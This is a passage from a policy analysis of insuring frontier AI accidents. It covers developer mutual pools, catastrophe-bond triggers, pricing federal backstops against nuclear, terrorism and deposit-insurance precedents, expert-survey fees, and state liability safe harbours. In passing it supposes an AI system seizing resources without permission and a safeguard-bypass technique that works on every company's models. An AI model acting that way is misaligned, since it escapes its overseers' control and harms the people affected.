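A $35 billion accident would then cost the developer $0.5 billion, the pool $20 billion and the government $14.5 billion. The developer at fault is also one of the pool's five members, so it owes $4 billion of the pool's payment and pays $4.5 billion altogether, or 13 per cent of the loss. Its four rivals together pay $16 billion.

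| Total loss | Developer's retention | Pool | Government | Total cost to the developer at fault | Its share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $0.5bn | $1.5bn | $0 | $0.8bn | 40% |
| $10bn | $0.5bn | $9.5bn | $0 | $2.4bn | 24% |
| $35bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | $14.5bn | $4.5bn | 13% |
| $100bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | $79.5bn | $4.5bn | 4.5% |

The developer's share of the loss falls as the accident gets worse. Once damage passes $20.5 billion, the developer pays nothing more, so the scheme gives it no financial reason to prevent a $35 billion accident from becoming a $100 billion one. If it also bought ordinary insurance for its retention, a $35 billion accident would cost it only $4 billion plus premiums.

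In the earlier example, a developer facing a possible $10 billion accident ran the full $60 million of tests only if it bore more than $4 billion of the damage. In the pool it would bear $2.4 billion, so it would stop at $20 million of tests. The pool could change this by charging the member at fault more. If that member paid 40 per cent of the pool's share and the other four paid 15 per cent each, it would bear $4.3 billion of a $10 billion loss and would run all the tests. Its rivals would also pay less, so they have good reason to support such a rule, but they would first have to agree on who was at fault.

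### Whether five companies can insure one another

A mutual of frontier AI developers might have only five members to share its losses. American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident across 95 reactors, and the mutuals that insure most of the world's shipping share theirs across thousands of vessels.

Suppose each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion accident in any year, and owes the full amount if it does. If the accidents are independent, a pool that splits losses equally gives each developer roughly a 10 per cent chance of owing about $2 billion. The expected cost is still $200 million a year, but a $2 billion bill is much less likely to bankrupt a developer. If instead one technique for getting round safeguards works on every company's models and causes a $10 billion accident at each, all five owe $10 billion even with the pool.

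Real risks lie between these cases. Developers train their models in similar ways and often rent computing power from the same cloud companies, but they use different safeguards and do not all release dangerous capabilities at once. A single accident could still weaken the pool if it made investors withdraw from AI companies just as the members had to pay.

Five companies will be bad at spreading risk, even through a mutual. Supporters can reasonably reply that the richest developers could pay several billion dollars without difficulty, that the mutual could spread some of the risk by selling catastrophe bonds, and that the government's layer exists for the cases the mutual cannot handle. The better argument for the mutual is that it gives each developer a financial reason to know what its rivals are doing.

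### Rivals as inspectors

That argument depends on competitors being willing to judge one another. Inspectors borrowed from rival companies would see unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses, and might pass that information to their employers. Members might judge one another leniently because each expects to be inspected in turn. Established companies could also write standards that a start-up could not afford to meet.

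Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends copying the institute through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. But most American electricity companies were regional monopolies when the operators founded the institute, so inspectors rarely came from a competitor. Frontier developers compete directly for customers, staff and investment. A mutual could reduce the risk of exposing members' secrets to rivals by employing its own inspectors, barring them from working for members for some years after they leave, and giving members only the conclusions. Insurance companies handle clients' secrets in much the same way.

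Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. American law partly exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust rules where the states regulate it, although the exemption does not protect boycotts. Setting premiums and investigating accidents look like ordinary insurance work. A rule that every member must delay a new model until it passes a test would be harder to defend, since it could keep products off the market and prices high. Because such a rule might do the most for safety, Congress could protect it explicitly, and require the mutual to admit any developer that meets its standards so that members cannot use the rule against newcomers.

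### Disputes over the trigger

After an accident, insurers and governments can save billions by arguing that their cover does not apply. The drug company Merck lost heavily in the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. The dispute concerned about $1.4 billion. An appeal court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the two sides settled before New Jersey's Supreme Court heard the case, in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

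To avoid this, CSIS wants Congress to define three things in advance: the kind of model failure that counts, the total loss that activates the scheme, and the official who certifies the event. That would help, but model failure will be difficult to define. If criminals use two companies' models and their own code to attack a power grid, a court could spend years deciding whether a model failed. If the law instead covered any large loss in which AI played a part, it would soon cover most cyberattacks. Relying on an official also brings politics into the decision, and the government has never certified an attack under the terrorism programme.

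AI Frontiers compares three possible triggers for its bonds. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow, and in the meantime victims go unpaid and investors do not know whether they have lost their money. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows quick payment, but the measure might miss a disaster that happens another way. Using total losses across the industry avoids having to decide whose model was to blame, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness. The commentary suggests combining the first two: a measurable failure would move money into a protected account, and a court would later decide whether to release it.

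Under the combined trigger, victims would know that the money exists, but they would still have to wait for the court. A scheme could pay their immediate expenses from the account, as nuclear insurers did for families near Three Mile Island.

### Whether to wait for loss data

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. If they are right, a federal backstop would be unnecessary and might discourage private insurers from offering larger policies.

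CSIS replies that a backstop that private insurance made unnecessary would never pay out and would cost nothing. That is too optimistic, because the promise of a backstop could itself make developers less careful. CSIS's better answer is to collect the loss data before Congress authorises anything, so that the government does not promise billions for a risk it has not measured.

But more data may not settle the question, because records of frequent, modest losses are little help in estimating the chance of a $35 billion accident. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues also argue that loss records go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. They want insurers to rely on tests of current systems as well. Such tests would give Congress some evidence about dangerous capabilities before anyone suffers a large loss.

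Delaying a public backstop also carries risks. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after September 2001, the lack of cover held up construction and disrupted aviation. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew AI cover in the same way. This is a worst-case estimate from a group that includes insurance sellers. Congress could draft the backstop now, name the certifying official and set the layers of loss that developers would cover, while leaving the government's share at zero until the data and tests justify more. Developers would then start paying for one another's accidents before taxpayers had committed any money.

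### Harm that money cannot repair

The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds are no use against a catastrophe that nobody could pay for afterwards. It calls for licences, independent tests before release, and a public authority that can stop a dangerous model.

AI Frontiers argues that its bonds would make even the worst disasters less likely, because developers would improve their safety practices to lower the coupon. This is plausible for precautions that prevent both moderate and extreme accidents, such as stronger isolation of models during tests. It is less plausible for precautions that matter only in extreme accidents, because neither bondholders nor developers have a financial reason to pay for them. A bondholder cannot lose more than the price of the bond, and under the layered example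 a developer pays the same $4.5 billion whether an accident does $35 billion of damage or kills a million people.

The objection is strongest against using insurance as a substitute for regulation, and most of these proposals don't do that. Trout writes that his liability rules don't replace regulation. The Common Dreams article proposes that Congress create a public system that includes liability and financial backstops. The remaining disagreement is about timing. Developers could form a mutual or sell bonds without waiting for Congress, and legislators might then feel less pressure to create an authority that can stop a dangerous model.

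## What public cover should cost, and why it is often too cheap

A government that promises to pay for the worst AI accidents gives developers something valuable even if no accident happens, and a private insurer would charge for it. Governments often charge too little or nothing, so taxpayers carry the risk without being fully paid for it, and developers have less reason to avoid accidents.

### What goes into a fair price

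The first part of a fair price is the expected loss. The Congressional Budget Office (2014), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, priced the federal terrorism insurance programme this way. It averaged possible losses, from zero to very large, weighting each by how likely industry experts thought it was. It described the result as the premium that would just offset the government's expected losses.

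Suppose the government agrees to pay for the part of an AI accident's damage between $20 billion and $60 billion. For simplicity, assume that any accident that reaches this $40 billion layer uses all of it. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $4 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, it is $400 million. Nobody has enough evidence to say which is closer. Even for reactors, which engineers understood much better, the American government's estimates of how often serious incidents would happen differed from those of nuclear insurers by a factor of fifty in the 1970s.

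This uncertainty raises the price. If officials think the two figures are equally likely to be right, the expected loss is $202 million, halfway between $4 million and $400 million. A compromise probability of 1 in 1,000 would give $40 million, about a fifth of the correct figure.

The second part is a charge for putting money at risk. A private insurer would need to hold $40 billion in reserve. At the 8 per cent return used in the earlier example, its investors would want $3.2 billion a year, far more than the expected loss.

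A government can charge less because it can borrow after an accident and doesn't need to keep $40 billion idle. But a price equal to the expected loss is probably too low. An AI accident of this size could also damage the economy, and taxpayers would then have to pay for it while their incomes were falling. If the government charges less than a fair price, the difference is a subsidy to the developer.

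### Estimates of the nuclear subsidy

Economists have tried to estimate the value of this kind of subsidy for American nuclear plants, whose liability the Price-Anderson Act limits. Anthony Heyes, an economist, argues in the magazine Regulation (2002) that the limit is a subsidy even if no accident ever exceeds it. If the government paid for his car insurance, he says, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. He is answering some defenders of the Act, who say there is no subsidy because no accident has ever exceeded the limit.

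Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the cost of full insurance from the premiums operators paid for partial insurance. Premiums for the first $160 million of cover indicate how often insurers expected small and medium accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had estimated the chance of a worst-case accident. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve through the two to estimate the chance of every loss in between, then added up the expected damage above the legal limit. By their estimate, the subsidy was $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, when the limit was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988.

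Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, report that this method rested on a misreading of the insurance policies. The insurers paid up to $160 million of the damage from any accident, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that they paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage in total. Part of each premium therefore covered large accidents, so the insurers expected fewer small and medium ones than Dubin and Rothwell had inferred. Correcting this reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million a year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

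The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 study of nuclear power, estimated the subsidy without using premiums. It took accident probabilities and death tolls from an engineering study of a plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from a study of a plant in Pennsylvania. It counted each death as $5 million of liability. The subsidy came to about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

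| Estimate | Evidence | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | Insurance premiums and one worst-case estimate | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | The same | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, before the 1988 change | The same, with the policy terms corrected | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, after the 1988 change | The same, with the policy terms corrected | $2.3 million |
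| Congressional Budget Office, with a limit of about $10 billion | Engineering studies of reactor accidents | $0.6 million |

The Congressional Budget Office's figure of $600,000 a year is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. It expects a $500 billion accident three times in every 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year. Smaller accidents may account for some of the gap, but the office doesn't explain it. It warns that its figure is only a rough check on the price of electricity, and that the price would rise by just 1 per cent even if the true subsidy were ten times larger.

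The premium method is also very sensitive to its assumptions. Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied it to a Canadian reactor using ten combinations of expert opinion about the worst case. The subsidy ranged from 0.67 million to 208 million Canadian dollars a year, a more than 300-fold range. Much of this variation comes from the shape of the fitted curve. In one scenario, experts gave a one-in-a-million yearly chance of at least $100 billion in damage. If the damage were exactly $100 billion, that chance would add only $100,000 a year to the expected loss, but the curve produced an expected loss of about $115 million.

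Heyes himself later called both American estimates unreliable. The method assumes that the insurer knows the real risk and has set the premium to match it. Heyes thinks nobody knows the real risk, which he calls "symmetric ignorance". He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor, even the bottom of that range is about $40 million a year, well above every estimate for the period after 1988. He gives no calculation for the range, so it is better evidence of his uncertainty than of the subsidy's size.

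Price-Anderson has brought the government a modest net revenue, as Trout and colleagues note, but that is little evidence of whether the price was fair. A government that sold the $40 billion AI layer for $1 million a year would probably make money for decades, even if the expected loss were $400 million a year, because an event with a 1-in-100 chance each year has a better-than-even chance of not happening for 50 years.

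### Terrorism, crops, floods and bank deposits

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal share of terrorism losses, although its expected cost is above zero. In 2015 the Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* projected that the programme would add $3.1 billion to federal spending over ten years, or about $310 million a year. It also projected about $3.5 billion in extra net revenue, mostly because the government would tax commercial policyholders after an attack. Beider and Torregrosa (2020), in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, also expected taxpayers to gain on average.

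The government recovers what it pays out only if Congress lets the Treasury collect the tax on policyholders. In one example from the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* (2022), terrorist attacks do $50.4 billion of insured damage and the government pays $31.2 billion of it. The Treasury would have to raise about $33 billion from policyholders. The office doubts that politicians would insist on collecting the tax soon after a disaster, especially in a weak economy. An AI programme on the same model would tax shops and hospitals for a developer's accident, and the developer's bill would not depend on how carefully it had tested.

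Federal crop insurance charges premiums in advance, and the government pays between 38 and 100 per cent of each farmer's premium. Full premiums are meant to match losses nationwide, but they don't reflect each farm's own risk. Private insurers sell the policies and decide how much of each one to keep. Because premiums don't reflect risk, insurers can keep most of the risk on the policies likely to be profitable and pass most of the risk on the others to the government. The same could happen with AI if insurers chose which developers' losses to pass to a public backstop, since they would know more about the developers than officials would.

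Federal flood insurance has run up debts because its premiums were too low for the risk. It borrowed heavily from the Treasury after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and again after later storms. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt in 2017, but the programme still owed more than $20 billion. Congress had voted in 2012 to bring premiums closer to the real risk, then reversed part of the change in 2014 after homeowners protested. A pricing system introduced in 2021 estimates the risk to each property, but the law still limits how quickly most homeowners' premiums can rise. Schernberg describes political backlash like the homeowners' protests as one of the constraints on public insurance schemes.

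The pricing of bank deposit insurance improved more slowly. For decades after the 1930s, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charged every bank the same basic rate, about 8 cents per $100 of deposits. A separate federal fund charged savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, on similar terms. In the 1980s many of these associations were close to bankruptcy. Their owners had little of their own money left to lose, and insured depositors had no reason to check how risky the associations were, so some associations offered high interest rates to attract deposits and lent the money to very risky projects. The fund became insolvent, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

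Congress responded in 1991 by requiring premiums that rose with risk. From 1993 the corporation graded each bank by its capital and its supervisors' opinion of it. But at first the safest banks paid 23 cents per $100 and the riskiest paid only 31. When the fund reached its target size, the law stopped the corporation from charging well-rated banks, and most banks paid nothing from 1996 to 2006. New banks received cover without having paid into the fund. Congress then let the corporation charge every bank again.

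A developer's safeguards are harder to measure than a bank's capital. Banks also fail often enough for officials to check whether their grades predicted failure, but AI accidents would be too rare for the officials running an AI fund to do the same. Those officials would also be tempted to stop charging for cover after a few years without a serious accident.

### Cover that nobody charges for

Some public cover has no price because no government decided to offer it. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. This makes it easier to raise money for risky but useful work. It also means that when a company cannot pay the damages it owes, its victims in effect insure it for free.

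In the earlier example, a developer with $1 billion in assets could cause a $10 billion loss and leave its victims to bear $9 billion of it, at an expected cost to them of $180 million. The developer pays nothing for this protection, which is worth nine times what it spends on testing.

This complicates the nuclear estimates, because they compare the Price-Anderson limit with a world in which operators insure against every possible loss. Atomic Insights, a blog that supports nuclear power, quotes a later article by Rothwell, who co-wrote the first estimate, which concludes that the Act has given the industry no direct subsidy. He reasons that without the Act, a company would buy whatever insurance it could find, and an accident that exceeded its cover would bankrupt it. Victims might then receive less than the industry's pool would pay them.

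Rothwell's comparison is fair for a small company that owns one reactor, but less convincing for a rich company, which would have to pay damages above the liability limit if the limit did not exist. For the same reason, a legal limit on AI liability would be worth far more to Alphabet than to a start-up.

An expected government rescue is another form of free cover, and it can also lower a developer's borrowing costs. Suppose lenders believe the government would never let a certain developer fail, so they charge it half a percentage point less interest. On $50 billion of debt, the developer would save $250 million a year without any legislator having voted on the subsidy.

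The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a recent example. Deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 per customer, and more than 90 per cent of the bank's deposits were above that limit. Regulators feared runs on other banks, so they protected all of the deposits, though not the shareholders. The bank had never paid a premium for this extra cover, and regulators recovered the cost through a special charge on other banks, mostly large ones.

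Lenders might not believe a government that promised never to rescue an AI developer if hospitals and the armed forces depended on that developer's models. The government could instead charge the developer in advance for the expected cost of a rescue, or require it to hold more assets of its own. Either measure would at least put the cost in a public budget or on the company's accounts.

### Loan guarantees and liability cover

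In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for a government "backstop" to help finance the chips it needed. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. Friar soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word "backstop" had confused her point. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

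Friar had been talking about a loan guarantee, under which the government repays lenders if the borrower cannot. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had talked to the economist Tyler Cowen about liability cover, which pays people harmed by an accident. He said he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. When the dispute broke out, he said he had meant disasters such as a large AI-assisted cyberattack. He said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, and that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies.

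Loan guarantees and liability cover need different prices because they cover different risks. The price of a loan guarantee depends on how likely the company is to sell enough to repay the debt. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* put the fair value of such guarantees at 9 to 21 per cent of the amount lent, so a guarantee on a $10 billion loan would be worth $0.9 billion to $2.1 billion. The price of liability cover depends on how much damage the product could do, since a company might repay every loan and still cause a disaster.

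If the government both guarantees a developer's loans and covers its liability, a serious accident could make the government pay the developer's lenders as well as its victims. A lender with a guarantee has less reason to ask about safety before lending. The office adds that severe adverse selection can make it impossible to charge borrowers the full cost of a guarantee, and the same could happen with liability cover. Making liability cover compulsory would prevent this, but only for developers under the country's jurisdiction.

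NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large government contracts, said in a September 2026 interview that a company with unlimited liability would have no option but to offer the government half the business and ask to be nationalised. He doubted that such a company could sell shares to the public, and expected its value to collapse if the government took a stake.

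Karp is right that some AI losses could be more than any company could pay. But most companies have no legal limit on what they can owe, and investors buy their shares because limited liability protects them from the company's debts.

Giving the government a half share of the company would be a form of premium. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth up to $500 billion, far more than any plausible expected loss on a $40 billion layer. But this premium would not fall when the developer improved its safeguards, and the private owners would still keep half of the profits from taking risks. Government directors could demand more testing, but the government, as part-owner, would also gain from faster sales. A stake alone would not oblige the government to pay victims, so Congress would have to promise that separately.

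### Trout's compulsory indemnity

In 2024, Trout proposed a government indemnity with a fee that rises with a developer's risk. It would be compulsory for every frontier developer, since those unable to pay the damages they might owe have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. The fee would be based on a survey of experts, including people who work for the developers. For the $40 billion layer described earlier, an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would produce a fee of $40 million a year. If better isolation of models during tests persuaded the experts to halve their estimate, the developer would save $20 million of that. The survey could also show the developer which dangers accounted for most of its fee.

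Experts have reasons to answer carelessly or dishonestly, however, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Trout therefore suggests the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

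Suppose 100 experts judge whether a model's yearly chance of causing a $40 billion loss is above 1 in 1,000. Thirty say yes, and each of them predicts that 35 per cent of the group will say yes. Seventy say no, and each predicts that 15 per cent will say yes. Experts receive a score for their answer, equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares. A second score deducts points for inaccurate predictions.

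| | Experts who say yes | Experts who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 30% | 70% |
| Average prediction of that share | 19% | 78% |
| Score for the answer | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.43 | −0.19 |

The minority does better here because more people said yes than the group expected. An expert cannot know this in advance, but still has a reason to answer honestly. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who believe yes predict more yes answers than those who believe no. An expert who believes no expects 15 per cent of the group to say yes, and expects the average prediction to be about 17 per cent because some of the others will predict 35. She therefore expects yes to be less common than predicted, so that answering yes would lose points and answering no would gain a few. The same reasoning leads an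 expert who believes yes to say so.

Prelec's result requires a large group whose members start from similar background beliefs and expect each other to be honest. Even then, the scores reward experts for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong. If nobody understands the risk, the method will produce an average of honest guesses. This is still better than the nuclear estimates, which treated one set of insurance premiums as if the insurers knew the size of the risk.

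The guesses matter most for the largest catastrophes. If a fee also included a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone in the United States, with each death valued at the $5 million that the Congressional Budget Office used for reactors, it would rise by about $1.7 billion a year. At one in a billion, it would rise by $1.7 million. No test or accident record could show experts which probability is closer to the truth.

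### What the fees would pay for

Trout would spend the fees on safety research and choose projects by quadratic financing, a rule for adding public money to private contributions. The rule takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the total. If five developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $25 million, of which $20 million is public. If one developer gives the whole $5 million, the project receives no public money. The public money therefore goes to research that several companies find useful.

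Fees spent on research are no longer available for victims, but a fund could not save enough in any case. At $400 million a year, collecting $40 billion would take 100 years, so the government would have to borrow after an early accident whether or not it had saved the fees. However, if the research succeeded and the fees fell, the research budget would fall too.

### Collusion and lobbying

Developers could cheat the survey by acting together. Suppose that 40 of the 100 experts work for developers, and that 20 of these privately believe "yes". All 40 agree to say "no" and to predict that half of the group will say "no". Only 10 experts then say "yes", and "no" becomes much more common than predicted. The answer score of those 10 honest experts drops to −0.97, while the score for saying "no" rises to 0.30. The colluding experts lose a little overall because their predictions are poor, but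 the lower fee could easily be worth more than that loss to their employers.

The government could limit the number of developers' employees on the panel, keep its membership secret, and give the survey results to an independent body that compares them with test results. Excluding developers' employees would reduce the risk of collusion further but would lose the people who know most about unreleased models. As another check, the government could require each developer to sell a small catastrophe bond, then ask the panel to explain any large difference between its estimate and the investors' price, after allowing for the extra return that investors demand.

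Quadratic financing has a similar weakness. A developer that wanted $25 million for a project useful mainly to itself could pass $1 million through each of five friendly organisations, which would count as separate supporters. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they could also agree to back one another's projects. Officials would have to check who was behind each contribution and whether the research had much to do with safety.

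Lobbying is harder to prevent, because Congress can change any formula. If legislators accepted an estimate of 1 in 10,000 when the real chance was 1 in 100, the developers would together save $396 million a year. Taxpayers would lose about $3 per household, too little for most people to notice. Homeowners and farmers have kept their premiums low even though each had far less to gain. Developers could also argue credibly for the lower estimate, since no one could prove it wrong.

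Trout favoured a single private insurer in 2025. This would keep legislators from influencing premiums up to the limit of the insurer's cover, but it would not set a price for the public cover above that limit.

Trout and colleagues point out that a government can also ask for something other than money in return for a backstop, such as security measures or disclosure. These conditions are useful when the right fee could be $4 million or $400 million, because an official can check that a developer has isolated its test computers without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. The government could require such precautions and also charge a fee, which it would review every year as new test results came in.

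## Protection from lawsuits in return for testing

Legislatures can also reward testing without paying for it, by giving developers a defence in court if they submit their models to certain checks. Some victims who would otherwise have won their cases then recover less, or nothing.

The defence comes in four strengths. The weakest lets the developer tell a jury that it passed the checks, as evidence of reasonable care. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court finds for the developer unless the victim proves certain facts. A cap limits what the developer pays even if it loses, and immunity stops the claim altogether.

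### Evidence for a jury to weigh

Connecticut has chosen the weakest form of this protection. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's pilot of independent verification organizations (IVOs) runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Each organization that applies names the harms it will check for, defines an acceptable level of risk for each and proposes a way to measure it. A developer that passes can use the result as evidence only when a private claimant sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved for that verifier.

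The benefit is small, because a developer could probably tell a jury about outside tests anyway. In other cases the Act may even hurt developers. Verifiers may check for privacy harms, but a developer cannot cite the result if someone sues only over leaked data. It also cannot cite the result when the state's attorney general or an agency brings the case. A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled its verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

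An early version of California's SB 813, listed by CalMatters, would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model at the time of the injury. The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 dropped this safe harbour. In the signed text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer can cite a clean audit, and a claimant could probably cite one that had warned the company.

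A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists both the state's Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California among the opponents. Businesses and the lawyers who sue them rarely oppose the same bill, and the final wording gives neither side much. It does not require developers to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a recognised standard does not by itself make a developer liable. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to the Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote it, but the state agency in charge has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs.

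### A presumption that victims must overturn

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would presume that a developer is not liable if a licensed IVO had verified its model and the injury arose from a risk that the IVO had checked. To overcome the presumption, a victim would have to prove that the developer did at least one of six things, and that this caused the injury:

- engaged in intentional or reckless misconduct
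- misled the IVO to get its approval
- broke a commitment it had made to the IVO
- failed to meet a condition of the approval
- hid a newly discovered risk, or other information that the IVO required
- ignored a correction that the IVO had ordered

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a developer that told its verifier the truth and did everything the verifier asked would win even if a reasonable company would have run more tests. Ohio's presumption covers every kind of liability, while California's abandoned one concerned only reasonable care and so would not have helped against a strict liability claim.

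Victims would also need stronger proof than usual. In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that something is more likely true than not. The Ohio bill would require "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning the claim must be highly probable. If a jury thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the developer hid a known flaw, the victim would normally win on that point but would lose on it under the bill.

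Under Ohio's proposed rule, the attorney general must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified causes a material harm of the kind the IVO checks for, although he may first give it a chance to fix the problem. Connecticut may revoke approval only if the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods, or on other listed grounds. Ohio's stricter rule should make IVOs less willing to please the developers who pay them, but an IVO could also lose its licence through bad luck. If it has verified 20 models, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing such a harm, it has an 18 per cent chance of facing revocation each year. It would therefore be safer for an IVO to verify only risks that hardly ever materialise.

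An IVO could also change its tests as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. A developer might therefore have the presumption for months after passing a weakened test.

Both the licence and the verification would be voluntary (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in committee in May 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*). The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few lawsuits at first.

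### A cap tied to federal review and insurance

After the attacks of September 2001, makers of products such as bomb detectors risked ruinous lawsuits if one failed during an attack. The U.S. *SAFETY Act* (2002) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security protect sellers of anti-terrorism technology against such claims. The criteria include proven usefulness and an extraordinarily large or unquantifiable risk of liability. Frontier AI developers could easily claim to face such a risk.

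The main level of protection, called designation, caps the seller's liability. The seller must carry liability insurance in an amount that the department certifies, according to OpenJurist's *6 USC 443*. It owes no more than that amount for all the claims from one attack, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations. The department cannot require more insurance than the seller can buy without unreasonably raising the product's price. FindLaw's *SAFETY Act Provides Sweeping Liability Limitations for Qualified Anti-Terrorism Products and Services* adds that victims cannot claim punitive damages, and that courts reduce victims' awards by what their own insurance pays them.

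Certification gives the seller a stronger defence. The statute, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the department to review the product's design and decide whether the product will work as intended and is safe to use. The seller supplies its own safety and hazard analyses. In return it gets a presumed "government contractor defence", which courts developed to protect companies that build military equipment to government specifications. FindLaw's critical commentary *The SAFETY Act of 2002* observes that this defence, which used to stop injured soldiers from suing arms makers, now stops civilians from suing the maker of a faulty gas mask.

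The SAFETY Act has two advantages over the state measures. The government itself reviews the product, and the insurance guarantees victims some money. But the insurance would cover little of the loss from a large AI accident. If a developer could buy only $300 million of cover, the highest figure reported for OpenAI, victims of a $10 billion accident would bear $9.7 billion. The insurer would pay the $300 million, so the developer would lose little beyond its premium and its reputation.

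It is hard to tell whether the Act has made products safer. No court had tested its protections by 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The closest thing to a test came after the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas concert, when MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel the gunman fired from, sued many of the victims to establish that its security contractor's certification also protected MGM. MGM then agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, so no court decided the question. Lawyers still recommend the Act to their clients. Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson (2026), in *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, write that it can greatly reduce a company's exposure to liability.

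### Immunity for developers that publish their methods

The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, tests and limitations, and a specification containing the instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to warn professionals about known ways the product fails. The bill sets no minimum test score. The model card only has to be as rigorous as others in the industry, so a weak one would be enough if other companies' cards were also weak.

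In return, people could sue the developer over the product's errors only if the developer had been reckless or had deliberately done wrong. The bill would override state law on this point, except for claims such as fraud. Its definition of an error includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Negligence law mainly covers foreseeable harm, so the bill would remove much of what victims can now sue for.

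Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour on a scan. The patient could not sue the developer but could still sue the radiologist, whose insurer would pay if the radiologist had been careless. If the radiologist had reasonably relied on the tool, the patient might get nothing. Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that the bill gives AI "blanket immunity", since professionals would remain responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). That is true, but they did not build the product and cannot test it as thoroughly as the developer can.

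The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, SB 3444, covers much larger accidents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would be liable for a "critical harm" only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

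To qualify, the developer would have to write and publish its own safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. The protocol would have to state whether and how the developer uses outside testers, but the developer could presumably state that it uses none. Alternatively, the developer could agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or give a federal agency access to its models for testing. None of these options would require a model to pass a test.

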